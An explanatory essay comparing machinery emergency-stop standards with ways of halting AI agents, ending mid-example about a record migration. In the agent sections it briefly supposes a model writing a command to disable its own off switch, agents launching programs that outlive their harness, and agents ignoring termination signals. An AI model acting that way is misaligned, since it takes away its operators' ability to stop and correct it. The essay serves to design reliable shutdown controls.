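# Controlled and immediate stops: machinery safety standards as a model for halting AI agents

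## Three ways to stop a machine

Machinery safety standards are technical rules for designing machines that do not injure people nearby. They distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and using that power to bring the machine to a stop before cutting it. The same choice arises with AI agents, which are AI models connected to programs that carry out the models' instructions. An agent may act in software, for instance by editing files or placing orders, or in the physical world through a robot.

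The people who run an agent need to decide which kind of stop to have at hand. An immediate stop would end the agent's ability to act at once, without its help. A controlled stop would first bring its work to an orderly halt and then end its ability to act. They might also want both, as the makers of industrial robots do. An argument from machines to agents has to start with what the machine stops do. The stop that cuts the power first often takes the longest to halt the machine, although it would be natural to assume otherwise.

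### The stop categories of IEC 60204-1

Engineers refer to the stops by numbers from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The sixth edition, *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2016), covers machines that are not carried by hand while working, whether they operate singly or in coordinated groups, on supplies of up to 1,000 volts AC or 1,500 volts DC. It is a general standard, and designers have to look elsewhere for many of the rules on guards, interlocks and controls that a particular kind of machine needs. The current text is the sixth edition with one amendment (IEC, 2021), which the committee plans to leave unchanged until 2027. A seventh edition is in preparation (BSI, *Safety of machinery*).

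The standard has three categories of stop. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019), a guide for machine designers from the German accident insurers' research institute, reproduces the wording.

A category 0 stop immediately removes power from a machine's actuators, the parts that produce motion, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders. The standard also calls this an uncontrolled stop, meaning that no powered device controls how the machine slows down, not that the stop is accidental or badly designed.

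Stop category 1 is a controlled stop. The actuators stay powered so they can stop the machine, and the power is cut once it has stopped.

Stop category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards.

| Stop category | When the power goes off | What controls the motion during the stop | How the machine ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At once | Friction, the load and any mechanical brake | At rest after a time that depends on the machine, power off |
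| 1 | Once the machine is at rest | The powered drive | At rest, power off |
| 2 | It stays on | The powered drive | At rest, power on, usually holding its position |

The category numbers do not rank the stops from worse to better. Category 2, for example, exists because a loss of power would ruin some work. Werner and colleagues describe a machine tool whose operator has to measure a workpiece halfway through machining. If the motor lost power, the workpiece or the tool could shift, and the machine would lose the exact position it needs to continue. So the drive brakes the axis, then holds it still while the operator measures. Rockwell Automation's *Stopping Sequences* states that a category 1 sequence ends by disabling the power electronics, while a category 2 sequence ends by applying holding torque.

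### Why an immediate cut can give a longer stop

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motor, which can then neither drive the machine nor brake it. The moving parts coast until friction, the load or a separate brake stops them.

How long a machine coasts after a category 0 stop depends on physical properties such as weight and friction, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page of instructions for the company's drives. The page says the function that carries out this stop is meant to prevent an unintended start, "not stop a motor". It warns operators to stay out of the machine's zone of operation while the machine coasts, and to keep other people out too. *Safe stop functions*, from another drive maker, Synapticon, says an uncontrolled coast lengthens the braking distance, so the machine needs more clear space around it. It adds that a sudden loss of torque at high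 speed can break tools or damage the workpiece.

Suppose a conveyor belt runs at 2 m/s. Friction alone slows it at 0.5 m/s², and its motor can brake it at 4 m/s². At a steady deceleration *a* from a speed *v*, the belt stops in time *v*/*a* and distance *v*²/(2*a*).

- In a category 0 stop the belt coasts for 2/0.5 = 4 seconds and travels 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 metres.
- In a category 1 stop the motor brakes it in 2/4 = 0.5 seconds, over 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres, and then the power goes off.

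Cutting the power immediately therefore takes eight times as long to stop the belt as braking with the motor, and the belt travels eight times as far. The ratio depends only on the two decelerations, so it holds at any speed, but the stopping distances grow with the square of the speed. At 4 m/s the belt would coast 16 metres after the power was cut, but travel only 2 metres with the motor braking.

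The stop category sets the order in which braking and loss of power occur, but the stopping distance also depends on the machine. Suppose the designer adds a mechanical brake that springs shut when the power fails and slows the belt at 4 m/s². In a category 0 stop, the belt would then also stop in half a metre, if the brake acted without delay. On a machine with very high friction, braking with the motor might shorten the distance only slightly. A load on a vertical axis may drop, rather than coast to a stop, when the motor loses power.

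### The drive functions that carry out a stop

In the belt example, the motor brakes when someone requests a stop. On a real machine, this braking is usually controlled by a drive, an electronic unit that powers the motor and regulates its speed. A second standard, IEC 61800-5-2, sets safety requirements for such drives, whose uses include robots, conveyors, centrifuges and cranes (IEC, 2016). This standard does not specify which hazards a given machine presents or which function would address them, so whoever builds or installs the machine has to work that out.

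Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a manufacturer's introduction to the drive standard, matches each stop category to one drive function: category 0 to safe torque off (STO), category 1 to safe stop 1 (SS1) and category 2 to safe stop 2 (SS2).

Safe torque off keeps any power that could produce force from reaching the motor. Werner and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One is to open a contactor, a heavy-duty switch, between the mains and the drive or between the drive and the motor. Another is pulse blocking. The drive makes the motor's current by switching power semiconductors on and off very fast, and when the switching pulses stop, the motor gets no useful current. Schneider Electric notes that when a function of this kind is built into the drive, the supply voltage can stay on, which saves cost and shortens the response time. The "removal of power" in a category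 0 stop therefore takes away the machine's ability to drive its own motion, but other parts of the equipment may stay live. Safe torque off gives no adequate protection against electric shock, so anyone working on the wiring needs a separate device to isolate it from the mains.

Safe stop 1 slows the motor and then performs safe torque off. Safe stop 2 slows the motor and then switches to safe operating stop, in which the motor keeps enough energy to resist outside forces and a monitoring circuit checks that it stays within a set distance of where it stopped. If the motor starts to move unexpectedly, the drive performs safe torque off. A category 1 stop therefore always ends with the same removal of power as a category 0 stop, and a category 2 stop does so if the motor fails to stay still.

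### A fixed delay or a monitored slowdown

If the motor does not brake during a category 1 stop, the result depends on what triggers the removal of power at the end. The drive standard allows more than one trigger.

The simplest version, SS1-t, uses a timer. The drive begins to brake, and safe torque off follows after a set time. SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t (safe stop 1 with time control according to EN 61800-5-2)* explains that the control system sends the drive a falling series of target speeds, and a device such as a safety relay with delayed disconnection removes the torque when the delay ends. Nothing monitors the braking, so SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t* warns that a faulty drive does not come to a stop and loses power only at the end of the delay. Schneider Electric says that the braking phase on its own equipment is ordinary control with no safety rating, and may not work as intended during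 a power failure or after an error. Safety therefore depends on the external delayed switch.

The alternative, SS1-r, adds a check on the slowdown, whose planned course engineers call the deceleration ramp. As SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-r* describes it, the drive triggers safe torque off in either of two events: the motor reaches standstill, or the monitored deceleration goes outside its limit. A motor that fails to slow down therefore loses its power early. (The standard also describes a third version, SS1-d, in which the safety function itself controls the deceleration. In 2019 Werner and colleagues knew of no product that used it.)

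The belt illustrates the difference. In this example, its power goes off after a fixed delay of 1 second. If the motor works, the belt stops after half a second and stands still, with the power on, for another half second. If the motor fails to brake and keeps driving the belt at 2 m/s, the belt travels 2 metres before the power goes off. It then coasts its usual 4 metres, covering 6 metres in all over 5 seconds.

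If monitoring detects the fault after 0.1 seconds, the belt travels only 0.2 metres under power before the drive cuts the torque. It then coasts 4 metres, for a total of 4.2 metres.

Werner and colleagues warn that the motor could even accelerate during an unmonitored delay. If it sped the belt up at 1 m/s² for the whole second, the belt would travel 2.5 metres under power, reach 3 m/s, and then coast a further 9 metres. Monitoring with the same reaction time of 0.1 seconds would keep the total distance to about 4.6 metres.

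| Illustrative belt, total travel | Cut at once | Fixed 1 s delay | Monitored slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor brakes as intended | 4 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Motor keeps driving at 2 m/s | 4 m | 6 m | 4.2 m |
| Motor speeds up at 1 m/s² | 4 m | 11.5 m | 4.6 m |

The first column is constant as long as the power cut works, because a category 0 stop doesn't rely on the motor. A category 1 stop is 3.5 metres shorter when the motor brakes correctly and longer when it doesn't. How much longer depends on how long the faulty motor keeps receiving power.

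Average stopping distance is a poor guide to choosing between these columns. If the only fault were a motor that keeps driving at 2 m/s, the fixed delay would have a shorter average than the immediate cut unless braking failed in nearly two stops out of three, and no usable motor fails that often. But suppose a roller 5 metres along the belt could crush the hand of a worker whose sleeve has caught. The immediate cut and the monitored slowdown stop the belt within that distance in every row of the table, while the fixed delay does so only when the motor brakes. A designer who plans for the fault would reject or shorten the fixed delay on this belt.

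Too short a delay can also make the belt travel further. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the power would go off while a healthy motor was still braking and the belt was moving at 0.8 m/s. The belt would then coast to a stop, travelling about 1.1 metres in all, roughly double the distance of a complete braked stop. If the motor keeps running instead of braking, each extra second of delay adds 2 metres to the belt's travel. The right delay is a little longer than the machine needs to stop, so somebody has to know its stopping time, including with the heaviest load.

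Werner and colleagues place the decision in the machine's risk assessment. SS1-t is unsuitable if the hazard makes an unnoticed failure to brake unacceptable. Their example is a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs on the order of tons. An unbalanced drum has to stop as quickly as possible because it could break loose. A long coast would be dangerous, and so would a defective drive that sped the drum up during a fixed delay. They call the monitored version "absolutely essential" for this machine. Even with monitoring, the response to a failed slowdown is safe torque off, after which the drum coasts. Monitoring detects the fault early, but if the motor fails to brake the drum, the machine needs another brake to do so.

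### How one robot maker implements the categories

The *Product manual* (2018) for the IRC5, a robot controller made by the engineering company ABB, describes both stops. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power in the drive units. In a category 1 stop, the servo motors bring the robot to rest, and the power goes off after about 1 second.

ABB's controller has separate inputs for emergency and protective stops. A person starts an emergency stop with a single action. By default it is category 0, which cuts power immediately, although the rules for emergency stops allow either category. Safety equipment starts protective stops automatically, for instance when a sensor detects a person near the robot. The three inputs for these more routine stops default to category 1, which is gentler. Whoever installs the robot can change the category in the system settings.

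Unlike the belt, a robot arm need not coast. According to ABB's *Stop modes*, which covers the same controller, the mechanical brakes engage as soon as the power goes in an uncontrolled (category 0) stop, and the motors help slow the arm by working as generators, turning its motion into electrical energy. The drawback is that the arm may leave its programmed path, because each joint may brake as fast as it can, according to *Glossaries*, an appendix to another robot manual. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to the path. For a robot that works close to a fixture, or with its gripper inside another machine, the arm's path during the stop may matter more than a few centimetres of stopping distance.

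Other makers use the labels somewhat differently. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists all three categories and describes category 2 as a stop along the trajectory with drive power maintained, but a footnote says the company's category 2 stops may be either SS1 or SS2. That does not fit the one-to-one pairing in Pilz's table. Werner and colleagues caution that drives can behave differently even when their terms and abbreviations are identical, and they refer designers to the device's manual. In Doosan Robotics' *Safety Settings*, the stop modes include safe torque off, safe stop 1 and safe stop 2, but users can choose only the first two for the emergency stop, and both end with the motors off.

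## What an emergency stop has to do

Doosan's limit on the emergency stop matches the general rule that an emergency stop has to end with the power to the actuators off. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for this function in ISO 13850, whose current edition is *Safety of machinery. Emergency stop function. Principles for design* (2015). The standard applies to every form of energy, so a hydraulic press and an electric conveyor have to meet the same requirements.

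ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop as a function, triggered by a single human action, that is meant to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to the machine or damage to the work in progress. The standard exempts hand-held and hand-operated machines, presumably because the user can let go or switch them off. It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### One action, available at all times

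An emergency leaves little time, and the person nearest the button may never have run the machine. The 1996 edition therefore called for devices that operators "and others who may need to operate them" could easily reach and use. It allowed mushroom-shaped push-buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and, in some applications, foot pedals without a protective cover. The device had to be red, against a yellow background where practicable, and every operator control station had to have one.

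Under the 2015 edition, the emergency stop must be available and operational at all times, and it overrides all other functions in every operating mode. Emergencies can arise during production, setting-up or cleaning, whether or not the machine is working normally. If the button worked only in some modes, a person would have to know the current mode before relying on it.

The one limit on the override is that an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions. The standard's examples are releasing trapped people and suppressing fires. If a press has closed on a worker's arm, a stop that also disabled the mechanism for opening the press would halt the press but leave the arm trapped.

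### Staying stopped until someone resets it

Once someone presses the button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may restart the operations it halted. Emergency stop buttons usually do this by latching, which means they lock in the pressed position.

Under the 1996 edition, the button must not be able to lock without sending the stop command. If the device fails, sending the command takes priority over locking. A button that stayed down without stopping anything would be dangerous because people would think the machine had stopped.

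Resetting the button must not restart the machine. It only permits a restart, which requires a separate start command. The person at the button may not be able to see everyone near the machine, and the second step leaves time to look. If several people have pressed different buttons, the machine cannot restart until someone has reset every button that was pressed, so one person cannot cancel another's stop by resetting a button elsewhere.

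The 1996 rules for pull-ropes, which often run the length of a conveyor, address the same concern. The whole rope should be visible from where a person resets it. Where that is impractical, the instructions should include inspecting the machinery along the full length before resetting. A rope that breaks or comes loose has to trigger the stop automatically.

Even so, a latched button does not make it safe to climb into a machine. According to a note in the 2015 edition, designers cannot count the emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up. Someone else could release the button, and a maintenance worker needs protection that other people cannot undo so easily.

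### Stopping without adding a hazard

The emergency stop has to halt dangerous movements "in an appropriate manner", without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention. Under ISO 13850, this may require the designer to decide how hard the machine brakes, which stop category it uses, and whether it needs a fixed shutdown sequence. Braking a loaded conveyor belt too hard, for instance, could throw its load at someone.

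According to the standard, some auxiliary equipment, such as brakes and magnetic chucks, may have to keep running after the actuators lose power. A magnetic chuck holds a workpiece in place. If an electrically powered one lost its supply while the workpiece was spinning, the piece could fly off, so the designer has to cut power to the drive and keep the chuck on.

Depending on the machine, an emergency stop may also reverse or limit a movement. For example, two rollers that have drawn in a hand might have to reverse or move apart. ISO 13850 permits such functions but leaves their design to other standards.

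"Without any further intervention" means that the person who presses the button doesn't have to do anything else to stop the machine. If a safe stop takes five steps in a particular order, the control system has to carry them out, which leaves the person free to help anyone who is hurt.

### Pressing without weighing the effects

Clause 4.1.1.6 of ISO 13850 requires designers to build the emergency stop function so that a decision to use it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The 1996 edition had no such clause, although it already required that the stop add no hazards.

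In the earlier example, a worker's sleeve is caught on the belt 5 metres from the roller, and it moves closer while a colleague thinks about whether to press the button. Because the belt coasts 4 metres if power is cut immediately, the colleague has half a second to press it. If the motor brakes as intended, the colleague has 2.25 seconds.

If the belt had two emergency buttons, one for each kind of stop, the better choice would depend on whether the motor could still brake, which the colleague could not tell by looking. If the colleague took a second to decide, the belt would carry the sleeve 2 metres in that time. An immediate cut would then be too late, because the belt would travel 6 metres in all.

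The designer is in a much better position to choose. A designer can measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load, find out how often the motor fails to brake, and decide whether to add monitoring or a mechanical brake. The 1996 edition therefore based the choice of category on the machine's risk assessment, in which the designer identifies the hazards and judges how likely and how severe the harm would be. The 2015 edition keeps this approach, so the designer chooses the kind of stop in advance and the person at the machine decides only whether to trigger it.

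This division of labour means the stop has to be acceptable whenever anyone might use it, because people will press it at moments the designer did not foresee, and sometimes by mistake. A stop that regularly wrecked expensive work could be unacceptable even if it never hurt anyone, since workers who knew this would hesitate to press it. The standard's definition of an emergency stop includes averting damage to work in progress.

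The clause allows a machine to respond differently in different states. A designer could program one shutdown sequence for when the machine is running at full speed and another for when it is holding a load, provided that the person still only has to press one button. But the designer has to work out these responses beforehand. If the designer has misjudged a situation, a bystander who sees the mistake cannot choose a better stop. The standard allows this risk so that people can decide quickly.

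### Why the power has to go off

The 1996 edition requires an emergency stop to be either category 0 or category 1 and to include removing the power source from the actuators. Its examples include switching off the supply to an electric motor, disengaging a clutch between the moving parts and their source of mechanical energy, and blocking the fluid that drives a hydraulic ram.

Category 2 fails this requirement because it leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, likewise classifies categories 0 and 1 as suitable for a shutdown in the event of danger and category 2 as unsuitable.

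Once the torque is off, the motor cannot move anything, whatever commands the ordinary control system sends. Safe stop 2 also has a power cut as a backup, which is a fair objection to excluding it, but the cut comes only after the monitoring has detected movement. Before then, the motor can shift a part by at least the permitted distance. Safety also depends on the monitoring for as long as the stop lasts, which could be hours if rescuers are working inside the machine.

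Power can also hold a load up, so a category 0 or 1 stop on a vertical axis needs a mechanical brake or some other support that works without the motor. This follows from the rule against additional hazards, and it is one reason the designer has to consider the rest of the machine when choosing a category.

### How much one button stops

A factory line may contain dozens of linked machines, and the person pressing a button needs it to stop the right ones. ISO 13850 defines the span of control of an emergency stop device as the part of the machinery it stops. By default the span covers the whole machine, but it can also cover one section or a group of machines, and spans may overlap.

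The standard allows smaller spans of control as an exception, when stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or affect production unnecessarily. For instance, a pump that cools a furnace might need to keep running when the conveyor next to it stops. When designers set the boundaries of each span, they have to consider what a person can see from the emergency stop device, whether that person could recognise a dangerous situation by sight, sound or smell, who might be exposed, and which hazards are in adjacent areas.

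An emergency stop that covers too little equipment can also be dangerous. If a press stops while the machine upstream keeps feeding it metal sheets, the sheets pile up. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that when machines are designed to work together, their stop controls, including emergency stops, can also halt related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous.

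If one line has several spans of control, people might hesitate over which button to press, which is the kind of hesitation clause 4.1.1.6 is meant to prevent. The standard therefore requires that a person can identify each span at the device and readily connect the device with the hazard it deals with. The button's location may be enough, or a pictogram can show the area. People should not have to read instructions or know the plant beforehand.

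Portable controls need particular care because people can mistake the red button on an unplugged unit for a working one. The 1996 edition warned of this confusion where workers can unplug a control unit.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops on robots

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. ISO 13850 therefore treats it as a complementary measure, which designers must not use in place of guards and other safety functions. On the example belt, a fixed guard that keeps sleeves away from the moving parts protects a worker who is alone and cannot reach any button.

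The distinction is especially clear with robots because people often have to enter their working area. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), distinguishes emergency stops from protective and normal stops.

A normal stop ends or interrupts ordinary work. The European Union requires machines to have a control that brings them safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Once the dangerous functions have stopped, the energy supply to the actuators must be cut off. If the work requires the power to stay on, for example while the operator measures a half-finished workpiece, the law allows an "operational stop", which is close to a category 2 stop. The machine must then monitor and maintain its standstill.

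An open guard can trigger a protective stop, just as a sensor can. Under the same law, a movable guard with an interlock, which links it to the machine's controls, must give a stop command whenever it is not closed and prevent a start until it is. If someone could open the guard and reach the moving parts before they stopped, the guard must also stay locked until the danger is over. With the guard locked, the worker has to wait at the gate for as long as the robot takes to stop.

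| Stop | What starts it | Motor power afterwards | What a restart requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The operator's stop control | Off, or on with monitoring in an operational stop | A start command |
| Protective | A guard or sensor, usually automatically | Depends on the category the designer has chosen | A closed guard or a clear area |
| Emergency | One human action | Off | A manual reset, then a separate start command |

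A robot may make a protective stop many times in a shift, each time a worker brings new parts, while emergency stops should be rare. A gentle stop reduces wear and spoils less work, which helps explain why ABB's controller defaults to the gentler category 1 for protective stops but not for emergency stops.

### From hardwired circuits to safety-rated electronics

Older rules required an emergency stop to remove power through hardwired parts. In a hardwired circuit, pressing the button opens contacts that interrupt the supply to the motor, or to a contactor that feeds the motor, with no software or data network in between. A switch can fail in only a few well-understood ways. A program could hang, or a faulty processor could ignore the button, and engineers once had no accepted method for showing that such failures were unlikely enough.

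The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 belongs to that period. The only control-device standard in its reference list covers electromechanical devices. The 1996 edition also requires "positive mechanical action". In an electrical button, this means that the button's movement forces the contacts apart through rigid parts rather than a spring, which might break or be too weak to free a stuck contact.

An annex to the 1996 edition already includes electronic speed controllers among the parts that may carry out an emergency stop, alongside contactors, valves and brakes. A category 1 stop needs a device such as a speed controller to slow the motor before the power goes off.

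The references had changed by the 2015 edition, which relies on ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 for the reliability of safety-related control systems. IEC 62061 expressly covers programmable electronic systems. ISO 13850 therefore came to accept safety-rated electronics sometime between 1996 and 2015, though the reference lists do not give a more exact date. Electronics are safety-rated when their designers have shown that dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely.

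The button has stayed mechanical, and the 2015 edition still refers to a standard for emergency stop devices with a mechanical latch. The edition describes the equipment as typically having input, processing and output elements. Electronics can now do the processing and the switching, as in pulse blocking, where no contact has to open. Designers used to satisfy the rules by choosing the right type of component, but now they have to show that the whole chain from the button to the motor is reliable enough.

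### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 13850 is a voluntary standard, but European Union law requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the Regulation gives the same date.

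The Regulation's requirements for emergency stops largely match those of ISO 13850. The devices must be clearly visible and quick to reach, and the function must work in every operating mode. The stop command must persist until someone releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The exemptions are also similar, though the European Union explains one of them more fully. A machine needs no emergency stop device if the device would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures the risk requires.

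The device must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". On a machine that coasts for a long time, such as the example belt, a category 1 stop fits this requirement better than an immediate power cut, as long as the designer has dealt with the possibility that the motor fails to brake.

Under another provision, a machine must not create a dangerous situation if it unexpectedly loses its power supply or communication network. It must not drop or eject a piece it is holding, and it must still be able to stop if someone has already given the command. A designer who meets this requirement has also solved much of the problem of designing a category 0 stop, because the machine must already cope with a sudden loss of power.

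The law applies to only some AI agents. It defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. A robot controlled by an agent can meet that definition, but an agent that only edits files or places orders does not. The law also covers software that serves as a safety component of a machine. EUROGIP reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, will move the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the detailed rules, which will cover such things as vision systems that detect people and could trigger a protective stop.

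Manufacturers have had a legal incentive to follow ISO 13850. Under an annex to the European version, a machine that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the 2006 directive's emergency-stop requirements once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The annex refers to the old directive and does not settle the standard's status under the new Regulation.

ISO 13850 is under review. ISO reviews its standards every five years. It confirmed this one unchanged in December 2020 and began the current review on 15 October 2025. By June 2026 ISO had circulated a summary of the review but had published no decision to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. The ISO committee's project list at that time included a new edition of ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, but not of ISO 13850. In August 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the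 2015 edition as current and under review.

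## What cutting power would mean for an AI agent

A machine's emergency stop ends by cutting power to its actuators. An agent that edits files or places orders has no actuators, and cutting power to the computer it runs on could also stop other jobs, so its operator has to find something other than power to cut.

### The model and the program around it

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, points out that a model's output does nothing by itself. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only emits a request, which the program that holds the email account must carry out. A model resisting shutdown may likewise write a command to disable its own off switch, but the command has no effect until a program executes it.

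The program is conventional software, so conventional measures halt it no matter what the model outputs. Perez lists revoking a credential, closing an account and cutting a connection.

Developers call this program a harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes its basic loop. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. An operator can break the loop by stopping the harness from sending requests, so that the model writes nothing more for this agent, or by making the harness ignore the replies, so that they have no effect. The model can go on serving other customers.

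"The program", as Perez uses the term, often consists of several programs: the software that drives the model, the connectors through which it calls tools, and the services at the other end, which may belong to different companies. An agent with permission to run commands can also start new programs that keep running outside the loop. Perez therefore concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

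### Matching the parts of a machine stop

Perez also makes a general comparison with machinery, citing the difference between an immediate power cut and a controlled wind-down in chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. He argues that the order of shutdown steps matters for agents too, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

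Most of the matches below between parts of a machine and parts of an agent are inferences, but other papers describe the agent's side. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) sets out how to shut down agents during testing. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can undo an agent's actions or hold them back.

| Part of a machine stop | Counterpart for an agent | Source for the agent's side | Source for the match |
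|---|---|---|---|
| Power to the actuators | The running process, network access and credentials | Perez; Lu | Inference |
| Motion | Actions under way | Joshi; Lu | Inference |
| Standstill | No pending effects | Lu; Perez | Perez, by way of chemical plants |
| Brakes | Transactions that a system can roll back | Mohammadi and colleagues | Inference |
| Reset | A bar on automatic restart | Lu | Inference |

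Killing an agent's process, revoking its credentials and cutting its network connection each leave some routes to harm open. Killing the process ends what that process was doing, but the credentials still work for any other program that has a copy. Revoking the credentials shuts the agent out of its accounts but leaves the process running, much as safe torque off disables a motor while other parts of the equipment stay live. An agent without a network connection can still delete files on its own computer. An immediate cut therefore has to cover every route by which the agent could do the harm in question.

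Perez distinguishes "hard stops", which revoke a system's identity and authorizations, from "soft stops", which collapse its permissions or its access to tools. Both take power away without first bringing the work to an orderly halt, so the distinction doesn't match the one between categories 0 and 1.

Friction slows a belt after its power is cut, but nothing comparable slows a software action already under way, which may run to its end. Joshi found this in Joshi's own harness, Crewroom. In one mode, when a 30-second command was interrupted, the harness immediately reported that it had been "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion in all three trials. When the harness's engine crashed mid-command, the command stopped too, also in all three trials, although Joshi saw commands outlive a crash in other harnesses.

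Many stop controls for agents are requests of this sort. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the controls in seven frameworks and protocols for building agents. In the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". OpenAI's Agents SDK cancels some tools at the next point where they pause and does not stop the others. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps. Microsoft's AutoGen kills the programs that execute code, but some tools and the current message still run to completion.

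*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across data centres and devices, reports 24 runs of a twelve-stage job that were each sent a cancellation after the third stage. In half the runs, the job checked for a cancellation before every stage and stopped with no further effect. In the other half, it never checked. The runs wrote 180 records in total, one per stage, so the twelve unchecked jobs ran all twelve stages (12 × 3 + 12 × 12 = 180).

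Standstill is harder to see in an agent than in a belt, because an agent that looks idle may have scheduled a task for midnight, handed work to another agent or launched a program that runs independently. Lu proposes keeping a record, out of the agent's reach, of everything the agent starts. A shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. A separate verifier then looks for anything still running or waiting. If the danger is immediate, the verifier checks after the shutdown so as not to delay it.

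Lu also describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Killing the agent would start the task, just as cutting a motor's power can drop the load on a vertical axis, so the controller has to disable the task first. It has no similar remedy for effects already outside its control, such as a change to another organisation's system.

An AI agent's equivalent of a brake could be a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a bounded piece of an agent's work. If the work fails its conditions, the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them, for instance by cancelling a booking.

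Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, sorts actions by how far it can undo them. Reversible actions, such as database writes, happen at once, and a compensating action undoes them if the transaction fails. Atomix can delay "bufferable" actions, such as writing a local file, until the transaction succeeds. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails and bank transfers, at a gate until then. Suppose an agent reserves a hotel and a car but fails to book a flight, and a confirmation email is waiting to be sent. Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint would not cancel the reservations or discard the email.

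In a test on simulated customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 57% of tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7% for most alternatives. Replaying the work from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%. Atomix's advantage for irreversible actions came from the gate. In another test, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid emails and let through all 500 valid ones.

*Cordon* (2026) reports a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds over 15 trials, measured on scripted failures with no model running.

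The effect of cutting power to an agent depends on what reverses its changes. If the agent has to do it, rollback resembles braking with the motor, and an immediate cut prevents it. If a database or a separate program does it, rollback is more like a brake that springs shut when the power fails. An operator could then cut the agent off at once and still have its changes undone, at least those that the system can reverse.

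A stopped machine stays stopped until a person resets it, but server software often restarts by itself because its operators want it to survive crashes. Joshi lists a fault in which the marker a harness keeps so that it can resume after a crash survives a deliberate stop, and the next restart continues the halted work. Lu would disable any saved instruction that could restart the work and require a checked configuration before anyone resumes it.

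### A request to terminate, then a kill

Unix-like operating systems, such as Linux, can already stop ordinary programs in two stages, by sending them two signals that correspond roughly to the two halves of a category 1 stop.

The first is SIGTERM, which the GNU C Library manual calls the normal way to "politely ask a program to terminate". A programmer can write a routine that runs when the signal arrives, to save the program's state and delete its temporary files, for example. The program can also block or ignore the signal.

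The second is SIGKILL, which ends the program immediately. The program cannot handle, block or ignore the signal, so it cannot clean up first. GNU recommends using SIGKILL only after a gentler signal has failed.

Linux man-pages' *signal(7)* lists one other signal that a program cannot refuse, SIGSTOP, which pauses the program and keeps it in memory until another signal resumes it. Like a category 2 stop, SIGSTOP leaves the power on, but it is not a controlled stop because the program freezes at whatever point it has reached. A sender can signal a single process or a whole group, so a kill sent only to the harness may miss a command the harness has launched.

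Many companies run their software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and keep it apart from other programs. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, part of the documentation for a system that manages containers across many computers, describes how the two signals combine:

1. An operator deletes a pod, which is a group of one or more containers.
2. Kubernetes runs any clean-up step that the developer has defined, then sends the termination signal to the main process in each container.
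3. The processes have a grace period to finish. The default is 30 seconds, and it includes the time taken by the clean-up step.
4. If any process is still running when the period ends, Kubernetes sends the kill signal.

The sequence is close to SS1-t, the category 1 stop with a timer, except that it ends as soon as the program exits, so a long grace period adds no delay when the program shuts down promptly. SS1-r monitors a motor's deceleration, but this sequence has no equivalent check on whether the program is winding down or continuing its task. An agent that ignored the signal could keep working for the full 30 seconds, and experiments would be needed to find out whether agents do this.

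The wait can also last longer than 30 seconds. If the Kubernetes software on that machine restarts during the wait, it begins the full grace period again.

An operator can also set the grace period to zero and force the deletion. Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without confirming that the processes have ended. The machine still gives them a short time before killing them, so the operator's screen briefly shows no pod while the agent is still running. The old rule that an emergency stop button must not lock without sending the stop command also keeps operators from wrongly believing that a stop has taken effect.

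By default, Kubernetes restarts a container that exits for any reason. Someone who logs in to the machine and kills the agent's process may therefore find it running again seconds later. Deleting the pod ends that pod for good, but a controller, the component that keeps a service running, may create a near-identical replacement. To stop the agent for longer, the operator has to change what the controller is set to maintain.

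### An agent halfway through moving customer records

Suppose a company has an agent move 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies each record to the new database and then deletes the original, taking half a second per record. Someone orders a stop when the agent has moved 599 records and has copied the 600th but not yet deleted the original.

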